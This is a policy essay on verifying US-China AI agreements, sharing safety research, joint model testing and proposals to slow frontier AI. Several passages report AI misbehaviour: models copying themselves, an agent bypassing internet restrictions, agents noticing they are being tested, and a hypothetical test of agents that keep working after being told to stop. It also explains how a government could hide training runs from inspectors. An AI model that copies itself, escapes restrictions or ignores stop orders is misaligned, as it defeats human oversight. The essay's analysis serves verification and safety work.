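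Whistle-blowers may reveal violations that instruments miss. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credited 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini credited 1,254. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would do so. With a team of 20, that chance falls to 18 per cent. A government could lower it further by choosing those 20 for their loyalty and watching them closely. As AI does more of the work, fewer people will witness it, so whistle-blowers might be least likely to expose secret projects in automated research.

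A whistle-blower who can report only to their own government cannot alert the other side if that government is cheating. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that staff meet inspectors regularly and in person, with questions restricted to agreed subjects. But engineers in either country might reasonably fear being charged with espionage for answering questions from the other country's inspectors.

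### A training run that shrinks

Suppose the two governments require companies to declare any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in California's law. On chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed, a run that lasts 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

At about a kilowatt per chip, including the rest of the server, the site draws 29 megawatts, enough that a satellite should find it. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a company can reach the same capability a year later with a third of the compute.

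| | Compute for the same capability | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| After 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9,600 | 9.6 MW |
| After 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3.2 MW |
| After 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,100 | 1.1 MW |

After one year, the company can build the same model without declaring it, at a site just too small for satellites to find reliably. If it instead uses just under the threshold amount of computing, it can build a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP the year before. A fixed computing threshold therefore allows more and more capable models. The rate of improvement is uncertain, but a slower rate would only delay the problem. Faster chips make the problem worse because a site can then do more computing with each megawatt.

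The governments could lower the threshold every year, but the rule would then cover more companies and smaller sites, until inspectors could no longer find them all. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals whose strict limits on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, which corresponds to a range of 290 to 290,000 of these chips. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't hold back a particular ability forever, but it can give governments time to prepare defences before that ability spreads.

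Even without better algorithms, a cheat could do the run with 9,600 chips over 300 days. A large company could also hide it inside its declared data centres. If power meters could account for the company's computing to within 5 per cent, a company with 600,000 chips could conceal the work of 30,000, which is enough for the whole run. The million or so chips that investigators may be unable to trace could do more than thirty such runs at once.

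### Work spread over many sites

In the first stage of training, the chips have to exchange results constantly, so companies prefer to keep them together or link them with very fast connections. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the company adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, the same process that answers a customer's question. Separate data centres can each produce some of the attempts, send them back with their scores, and occasionally receive an updated model.

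A company could therefore divide the 29,000 chips among ten sites that draw 2.9 megawatts each. It could also mix the work with its customers' requests in publicly known data centres. Post-training probably now takes a large share of the leading companies' compute, so a rule that counted only the first stage of training would miss much of that compute.

Automated research is even harder to detect. An AI agent improving a training program uses a chip in much the same way as one fixing a bank's website. Inspectors can sometimes use power readings to distinguish training from inference, but not to distinguish between these two agents. They would need records of which model answered which request, and perhaps some of the requests themselves, which companies and their customers would be very reluctant to hand over.

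Spreading the work across more sites makes satellites less useful for detecting cheating, so chip registers and whistle-blowers become more important. The chips still come from a few factories, and more sites mean more people who might report the cheating.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments faced a similar conflict between verification and secrecy during the Cold War. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered to allow three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, but Washington asked for seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* explains that seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, while every inspection was also a chance to spy. The two governments didn't agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

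Later inspectors found ways to check one fact while learning little else. The 1987 INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so American inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming through the launch canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the same two missiles to argue that AI has no comparable test for whether a system will cause harm. That objection is strong against rules about what a model may do but weaker against limits on compute, since inspectors can count chips and measure electricity.

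Inspecting AI also carries a greater risk of theft than inspecting missiles, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. Baker and colleagues propose a small computer cluster that both countries guard. The inspecting country supplies and protects the machines, so it can trust the result. The other country controls everything that leaves the room, which might be a single "yes" or "no". *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, similarly combines simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres with a special data centre that both sides have checked. Lawfare describes existing mathematical techniques that let one country run agreed code on its private data and prove the result to another without showing the data.

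These techniques protect the data at an inspected facility, but they can't prove that no other facility exists. Each new question may also reveal a little of the protected data. The War on the Rocks article argues that better verification can undermine itself, because more powerful analysis catches more violations but also reveals more secrets from the same measurements. The inspected country then has a reason to share less, which leaves the inspector less certain and gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more.

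False alarms could do as much damage as leaks. A hash might fail to match because someone cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the software had a fault. If every mismatch counts as a violation, the agreement won't last long, but if a country can always blame a fault, it can cheat with little risk. The two governments would need to agree in advance on how to respond to a mismatch, perhaps with a written question, then a repeat of the calculation, then a visit.

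*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying limits on AI would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. Preparing for nuclear verification took a long time. A 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests came into force only in 1990, two years after American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites.

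### Years away, or possible now?

Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reported in June, without naming an official, that the US government considered verification tools too immature for a treaty. Baker and colleagues had reached a broadly similar judgement about the technical methods in 2025, before the present pilots. They thought a determined state could get around these methods until researchers made substantial progress. But the working draft on network taps sets targets for a system that engineers could install in weeks or months, using existing parts, for less than a tenth of the cost of the chips it monitors. Nobody has yet shown that the design would work against a hostile government.

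More money could make verification methods ready sooner. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million of grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, enough to buy about 140 H100s. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for Washington to speed up research on verification, even though they are unsure that slowing AI would be wise. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, also describes methods at different stages of maturity that need more testing.

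Whether coarse methods are good enough depends on how much a government would gain from an undetected violation. A rational government won't cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain, and with a 10 per cent chance, more than ten times. If a government expects cheating to bring a decisive and permanent lead, hardly any penalty would be large enough to deter it. Such a government would rightly reject a cap verified only by coarse evidence.

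A duty to declare large training runs would require much less than a limit on development. Both countries could keep developing AI, and each would have some warning of what the other was building. If inspectors missed a run, the other country would lose some warning but would not have given up any research of its own. The two countries could begin now by declaring their largest sites and runs, which could be checked against satellite images, electricity use and chip sales. Earlier warning would also reduce how much each government needs to trust the other before it makes sense to slow its own development.

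Officials could start to treat a rough system as reliable. A government might pass every check while training its best model somewhere nobody was checking. So the two governments shouldn't make a promise to slow down depend on these early checks until engineers have tried hard to defeat them.

### What each government could accept

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much permission they need, which is a good guide to how politically difficult each would be. The United States and China already photograph each other's territory from satellites without permission, but any check inside a data centre needs consent.

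| Measure | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Already uses them | Already uses them |
| Declaring the largest training runs | Possible, if it brings no cap | Possible, if it doesn't expose chip supplies |
| A shared chip register | Would resist for military sites | Would resist while the chip controls last |
| Each country inspects its own companies and shares a summary | Possible, but needs new legal powers | Probably the easiest |
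| Foreign inspectors in private laboratories | Very unlikely soon | Very unlikely soon |
| Tracking built into American chips | Attractive | Unacceptable |
| Monitoring devices that both countries build and test | Possible as a trial | Possible as a trial |

These are guesses, but recent behaviour supports several of them. An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese account of the September summit, reports that Trump said he would rather not work more closely with China on AI because the United States was so far ahead. That rules out a cap for now, though perhaps not an exchange of warnings. Beijing's distrust is more specific. According to Free Times, it rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers proposed making chips report their location and letting Washington disable them remotely. Washington could also learn from a full register how many chips Huawei makes and how many smuggled chips Chinese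 companies own, which would help it tighten export controls.

National inspections fit both systems better. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, an interview with the analyst Poe Zhao, explains that Chinese regulators may already examine the training data and algorithms behind a public service. They don't give an independent evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory, which Amodei has proposed for American companies. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports signs that protection for AI whistle-blowers could win enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

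A government that wanted to cheat could falsify its own summary. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) raises the same objection to self-reporting by companies. Each country would have to check the other's summaries against its own satellite images and intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest that citizens of other countries might eventually do the inspecting. Both governments might find them less threatening than each other's officials.

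Limits are hardest to verify at military sites. The Oxford report predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons, and neither government is likely to let anyone monitor its secret data centres. But if the agreement exempts them entirely, a government can move a banned training run into one. As a partial solution, each government could declare how much electricity each exempt site may use, without disclosing what it does there. Satellites could then give some idea of whether a site had grown.

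The two governments could learn more from a small trial than from another year of argument. Each could set up one rack of ordinary chips with the same monitoring devices and let the other's engineers try to run a job on it undetected. Neither country would want to reveal its best methods of attack, so if every attempt failed, that would be only weak evidence that the monitoring works. A successful attack would expose a fault that engineers could fix before anyone had to depend on the system.

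## What safety knowledge rivals can share

Before American and Chinese engineers can test monitoring devices together, each government has to decide what its engineers may tell the other side. Sharing safety research can be risky because some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful.

Some safety methods also make a model more useful, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This teaches the model to refuse requests for help with a bomb, and also to follow instructions, which is a large part of what made ChatGPT popular. A laboratory that shared a better version of the method with a rival would probably improve the rival's product too.

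Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar problem. A tester has to try hard to make the model succeed, so a good test also shows how to get the best performance from it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". The instruction is useful in testing, but it also improved performance on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have it built in.

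In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an open-weight model from Meta had made a working copy of itself in 50% of their trials, and one from Alibaba had done so in 90%. The researchers had written software that let the models plan and run commands. Other laboratories would want to use that software to check the result, but people trying to build a program that spreads by itself would want it too.

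Rivals have shared sensitive safety knowledge before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

### Where the leaks are

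Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of cooperation. It could advance AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets such as weak points in a power grid, or give the rival a chance to do damage, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They assess four areas of research for these dangers.

| Area | Benefit | Possible leak | Safer form of exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
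| Verification tools | Devices that both countries trust because both helped design them | How each country's chips and data-centre security work | Publish the design and pay outsiders to find flaws |
| Protocols and standards | A common definition of an incident or a danger threshold | Little, if they record what both already know | Agree on outcomes and leave the methods to each country |
| Evaluation methods | Test results that the other country can interpret | Ways to draw out a dangerous ability | Share scoring rules and harmless examples, but keep the dangerous questions |
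| Infrastructure | Compatible test software, perhaps shared computers | Computing power the rival could use for something else | Share open-source software, but no chips |

Bucknall and colleagues think the first two areas are the easiest. A verification tool only has to confirm what a country has already declared, so its designers can limit what it reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, governments allowed surveillance flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A monitoring device could similarly report how much computing a site had done without revealing its purpose.

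Sharing protocols reveals little sensitive information, but agreeing on them is politically difficult because governments use international standards to favour their own companies. In February, CAISI said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in international talks on AI testing, according to NIST. Washington would be very unlikely to sign a joint standard that listed export controls as an AI risk, as China's own framework does.

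The other two areas, evaluations and infrastructure, are too broad to rank. A test of whether a model invents facts and a test of whether it can design a pathogen are both evaluations, but only the second is dangerous to share. Infrastructure includes both Inspect, a testing program that UK AISI already gives away, and a shared computing cluster, which would conflict with American chip controls. The subject of the research is therefore a better guide to what rivals can share than its type.

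Methods for protecting model weights are a less obvious candidate for sharing. Neither government wants criminals to steal a frontier model, and the two could agree on how an inspector would check a laboratory's security without learning the details. Their intelligence agencies might object, since better security would also keep them out of the other country's laboratories.

### What friendly institutes found

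Government institutes on good terms already test models together and have found it surprisingly difficult. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first trial in 2024. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes it as a proof of concept. The network has since changed its name to emphasize measurement. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members, including the United States but not China.

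The network's second test covered two models in ten languages, and its members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that some prompts that were harmful in one country were not harmful in another. One concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had already expired in Canada. This problem would be much worse in a test run jointly by the United States and China. A model asked to write a leaflet criticizing the government is expected to help in the United States and to refuse in China, so a joint test would have to leave politics out.

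The institutes also had trouble with scoring. A language model judged the answers first, and human reviewers disagreed with it on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. Most often, the tested model had given a warning and then helped anyway, and the judge had treated the warning as sufficient. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) measured how consistently five models judged material across 25 languages. The models averaged about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and larger models were not reliably better.

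Agents were harder to test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the third test, the automated judges disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were too strict. An American team working in English and a Chinese team working in Mandarin could therefore use the same judge and get errors in opposite directions.

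People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Some agents failed because a translator had changed a name in the task but not in the software the agent needed. Other agents said they were in a simulation, which makes their good behaviour less convincing.

For the hacking part of the test, Britain, the European Union and Australia started from identical settings and then changed them one at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Rivals would do better to spend their time agreeing on which tasks to use than on how to word the instructions.

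### Two institutes, one model

Suppose CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory want to know how often an AI agent keeps working after a person tells it to stop. They choose an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, so each can download it and neither has to hand over any weights. They then agree on a protocol:

1. Both give the agent the same tools, the same simulated company network and the same limit on computing.
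2. A run counts as a failure if the agent takes any further step towards its task after the order to stop, or interferes with the order.
3. Each institute writes 200 tasks of its own and keeps them secret. It sends the other a hash of the tasks before the test, so it can't quietly replace them later.
4. Each sends back its settings and its failure rate.

CAISI reports failures in about 12 per cent of runs and Shanghai in about 5 per cent. With 200 runs each, chance alone would produce a gap that large just over 1 per cent of the time. American officials might conclude that Shanghai was protecting a Chinese company.

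But the graders could account for the whole difference. Let *r* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that a grader catches, and *f* the share of safe runs that it wrongly marks as failures. Then

reported rate = s × r + f × (1 − r).

Suppose the true failure rate is 10 per cent in both places. If CAISI's grader catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly fails 3 per cent of safe runs, CAISI will report 11.7 per cent. If Shanghai's grader catches only 45 per cent of failures and wrongly fails 0.5 per cent of safe runs, Shanghai will report about 5 per cent.

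The institutes can find this out without showing each other a single secret task. They write 200 harmless transcripts together, half of them showing a failure, and have both graders mark them. Each then knows its own *s* and *f* and can correct its result:

r = (reported rate − f) ÷ (s − f).

After the correction, both institutes get 10 per cent. The correction is rough, because 100 sample failures would measure the share Shanghai's grader catches to within only about 10 percentage points. That uncertainty alone would put Shanghai's corrected figure between 8 and 13 per cent, which is still enough to clear Shanghai of suspicion. A few dozen shared tasks would show whether one institute's secret tasks were harder.

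Each institute would learn whether the other's testers can find a known kind of failure, and would give away very little. They would need to know this before relying on each other's results for closed models. Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies, so Shanghai would probably have to rely on CAISI's results for Claude. If neither institute reported any failures, they would have to ask whether the model had recognized the test.

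### What scientists have agreed

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed more easily than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in England in October 2023. Participants have included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In their first statement, the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing the following March, they proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They called for research on verification in Venice that September, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they asked governments to require safety assurances from developers.

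The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 lists research problems in assessing AI risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed, including researchers from leading American companies and Chinese universities. The list is weaker evidence of common ground than the Beijing red lines, because people can agree on what to study without agreeing on what to forbid.

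Scientists from the two countries also write papers together. Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua expert on public policy, joined Hinton and Bengio in writing a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks. They argued that governments should be ready to halt development if a model showed worrying abilities. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of these papers have none.

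It is much harder to show that such meetings change policy. The best evidence comes from the Cold War. In 1986, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismographs near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Two years later, the two governments were measuring each other's explosions.

For AI, the evidence that scientists' dialogues influence policy is circumstantial. Xue has signed statements from the dialogues and has led a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance, so the ideas could reach officials through him. According to the Indian Express, China's latest safety framework lists models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. The first two resemble the Beijing red lines, but officials could have added the third in response to the summer's break-ins, without any influence from scientists.

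Any influence was slow. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that at the Geneva talks, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Chinese scientists had signed the red lines only two months earlier.

### Spies, laws and bargaining

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks Beijing may use safety talks to win concessions that help it close the gap in AI. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* reports that he would keep the dialogue narrow while tightening export controls. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials, for their part, see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

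Some American supporters of the talks have made that suspicion worse. Former officials told the South China Morning Post that a dialogue would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a good argument to make in Congress, but a Chinese security official who read it would have a strong reason not to send engineers to the talks.

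The fear of espionage has some basis. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of flaws that they say allow American surveillance. An engineer on a joint project would see the other team's questions, which alone can reveal what that team has been working on.

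American law already discourages such projects. When the two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out critical technologies such as AI. Telling a foreign citizen about controlled technology can count as an export, even inside the United States. The rules exempt most research that scientists intend to publish, which fits safety work fairly well. But a young researcher may avoid even a legal collaboration if an investigation could end their career. Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department prosecuted several academics whose cases later collapsed.

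These objections are strong against exchanging staff, laboratory access or methods for drawing out dangerous abilities, but weak against common definitions, published software and test scores for models that anyone can download. The United States would also benefit from safer Chinese models, because American companies use them. MacCarthy names Airbnb and DoorDash among the users.

China might also stop sharing safety knowledge when it matters most. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the research firm Trivium, says Beijing's handling of Covid-19 suggests it would stop sharing information after a major AI security incident. The two countries should therefore exchange test methods before an incident, when neither has a failure to hide.

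### What developers must do before release

Bessent's wish to exchange good practice on testing models before release is the closest the US government has come to offering this. His tone has also changed since May, when he spoke of putting in "US best practices, US values" and rolling them out to the world, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. An exchange implies that Americans might learn something too, though he may only have been trying to be polite to his hosts before a summit.

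The Carnegie Endowment also wants the two countries to start with methods for testing models for extreme risks, because these tests are new and mostly unstandardized in both. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that government technical experts meet regularly without trading concessions. Such meetings would suit work on testing, because a test method is more useful to its owner when others use it and find its faults.

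Finding the right people will be awkward. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions, and that China has a similar problem. If Bessent and He Lifeng choose the delegates, they need to include CAISI and the CAC's technical committee.

Gilad Abiri wants the governments to do more than exchange methods. He argues in Caixin that incident warnings work only after something has gone wrong, so the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. He thinks an idea that has become American policy stands in the way. The present rules don't help either, because federal testing is voluntary.

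Beijing has noticed the same gap. In August, Yuyuan Tantian demanded proof, before any "substantive" talks, that American companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Washington can't supply that proof yet, but China isn't in a strong position to insist on it because its own mandatory tests don't cover weapons or loss of control.

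Abiri's proposal could start with one duty that each country writes into its own rules. Before a company publishes a model's weights, someone outside the team that built it would have to test whether it helps with pathogens or cyberattacks and whether it stops when told to. The governments would agree on what the test must measure, but each would use its own questions. China could put the duty in its coming standard for AI agents. The American companies that signed the White House accord have to agree on minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, and they could include the duty in those standards until Congress acts. Officials could compare the two drafts while both are still easy to change, and neither draft would need to contain anything secret.

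## Terms of a lasting arrangement: pace, reassurance and reciprocity

Warnings, shared tests and a rule on nuclear launches would still leave both countries free to develop AI as fast as they can. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developing AI this way had become too dangerous. Amodei proposed that AI companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that those countries' governments try to reach terms with China.

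His is one of four positions on what the two countries should settle and who should be ahead when they do.

| Position | What its supporters have to believe | American holders | Chinese holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win first and set the terms | A lead can become decisive, and the winner will control its own AI | Trump and Bessent, in their speeches | No senior official says so openly |
| Keep a lead, then negotiate a slower pace | The lead is long enough to spend, and China will bargain from behind | Amodei | None known |
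| Agree narrow safeguards and keep competing | Warnings and tests can handle most of the danger | Trump and Bessent, in their negotiations | The Foreign Ministry |
| Halt the most dangerous development by treaty | Nobody can yet control such systems, and inspectors could catch a cheat | The campaign group Pause AI | No known official, though scientists such as Andrew Yao have backed red lines |

### Winning first

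Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent has said that "nothing else would matter" if China led, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. This view is attractive because a country far enough ahead wouldn't need to trust anyone. Anthropic has argued more mildly that democracies must lead in AI because leading countries can shape its rules.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy and logistics also matter. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant. A lead of half a year is too small for the United States to dictate terms, and a much larger one could provoke the kind of attack that Katzke and Futerman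 warn about.

### Keeping a lead while slowing down

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. He thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer because it is helping to build its own successors. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger.

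The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the co-founder supports limits on chips and chipmaking machines, and measures against unauthorized distillation, to keep China from overtaking the United States in the meantime. He would also seek an agreement with Beijing at one of four levels, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the Cold War.

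The American lead of about half a year is too short for the plan, because Amodei wants a year or two. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers one way around this. Chinese laboratories can distil American models, borrow proven methods, and buy similar training data months later for less money. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

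Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, relies on compute instead. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart and does research about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to a square-root rule:

relative speed ≈ √(relative compute), and √3.5 ≈ 1.9.

By this rule, the American laboratory could cut its research compute to 29 per cent (1 ÷ 3.5) and still keep up. If it kept 57 per cent, twice the Chinese laboratory's compute, it would be 1.4 times as fast and could use the rest for safety and security.

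Both arguments weaken if China responds. Parrack considers whether China might pool its compute. If four equal Chinese laboratories did so, they would together have slightly more compute than a leading American laboratory, which has 3.5 times as much as each of them. A follower also keeps its advantages until it catches up, so a complete American halt could still erase the lead in about seven months. The United States can probably stay ahead through a year or two of somewhat slower progress, but it can't stay ahead if it stops for that long.

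China also has little reason to accept a plan meant to keep it behind. The New Indian Express applies the race model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a trailing country stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more. It also points out that Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci, a reader of The Straits Times, thought it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate, and suggested starting with what both countries stand to lose.

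Amodei has a commercial interest too. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. This conflict of interest is a good reason to let someone else set the pace, but it doesn't show that the present pace is safe.

### Narrow safeguards

The two governments have so far negotiated only about the third position, which doesn't require either country to fall behind or to say how the contest should end. Safety rules at home would also have little effect on America's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the effect of the concrete rules that safety campaigners want at perhaps 1 or 2 per cent.

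But safeguards may not be enough if the underlying problem takes years to solve. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks making superintelligent AI reliably safe will take many years of slower development. If so, a warning line would help with accidents like this summer's but would do little about a system that designs its own successors faster than people can study them. Nobody knows how long the work will take, but Anthropic's difficulty in testing Opus 4.6 is some evidence that testers are already falling behind.

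Narrow safeguards can also prepare for a larger agreement. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI ability and to prepare verification measures. Neither government would have to decide yet whether to slow AI development.

### A treaty to halt

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and the Party seemed determined to build superintelligence, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Pause AI wants an international treaty that China would also have to sign. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic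 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Officials would struggle to apply that test, because a developer may not know whether it can control a system until it has built it. A treaty would need a measurable substitute such as compute, but a fixed compute limit allows stronger models every year. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that companies can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about AI more than he argues for it. Much of the disagreement between the second and fourth positions depends on whether that optimism is right.

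### What companies have done alone

In July more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. They were asking for the means to slow down, and the letter did not commit their employers to anything.

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September it suspended training and other work on its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions, and then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might not have been slower overall.

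Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsympathetic account, reports that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", but it is about a ninth of the shortest period he thinks the world needs. Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

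Anthropic also waits 14 days before letting a new model that advances the frontier work on future models, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If training each successor took a month, a 14-day wait would allow about eight generations a year, a 60-day wait four and a 90-day wait three. The rule would slow the cycle without limiting how much models could improve with each generation.

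A company could also pause first to invite its rivals to do the same. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a developer that stops work on new capabilities, moves its staff to safety and products, and resumes if nobody follows. Irving admits that the company would have to judge its rivals' intentions from ambiguous evidence, which companies seldom like to do. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted delays of weeks, but neither has yet continued one while a competitor pulled ahead.

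### How Beijing and Trump answered

On 14 September a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the calls to slow down. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reports that the question also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security. Guo may have been rejecting that claim as much as the idea of a slower pace.

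Like China Daily's editorial, a blunter one in Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance. It added that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, which quotes the Global Times editorial, reports that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown on safety grounds either.

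Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" the same day and said the United States had to beat China. He said the critics were helping people who wanted to stop AI, and "that could also be China". In Shenzhen two months later he was more willing to admit risks, but said he didn't want to do anything that could destroy the technology's potential, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

The Chinese editorials treat a slowdown as an American scheme, while Trump suspects that it would serve China, and they can't both be right. A proposal that specified what each country would give up might be better received than another general appeal for caution.

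### Reassurance about the lead

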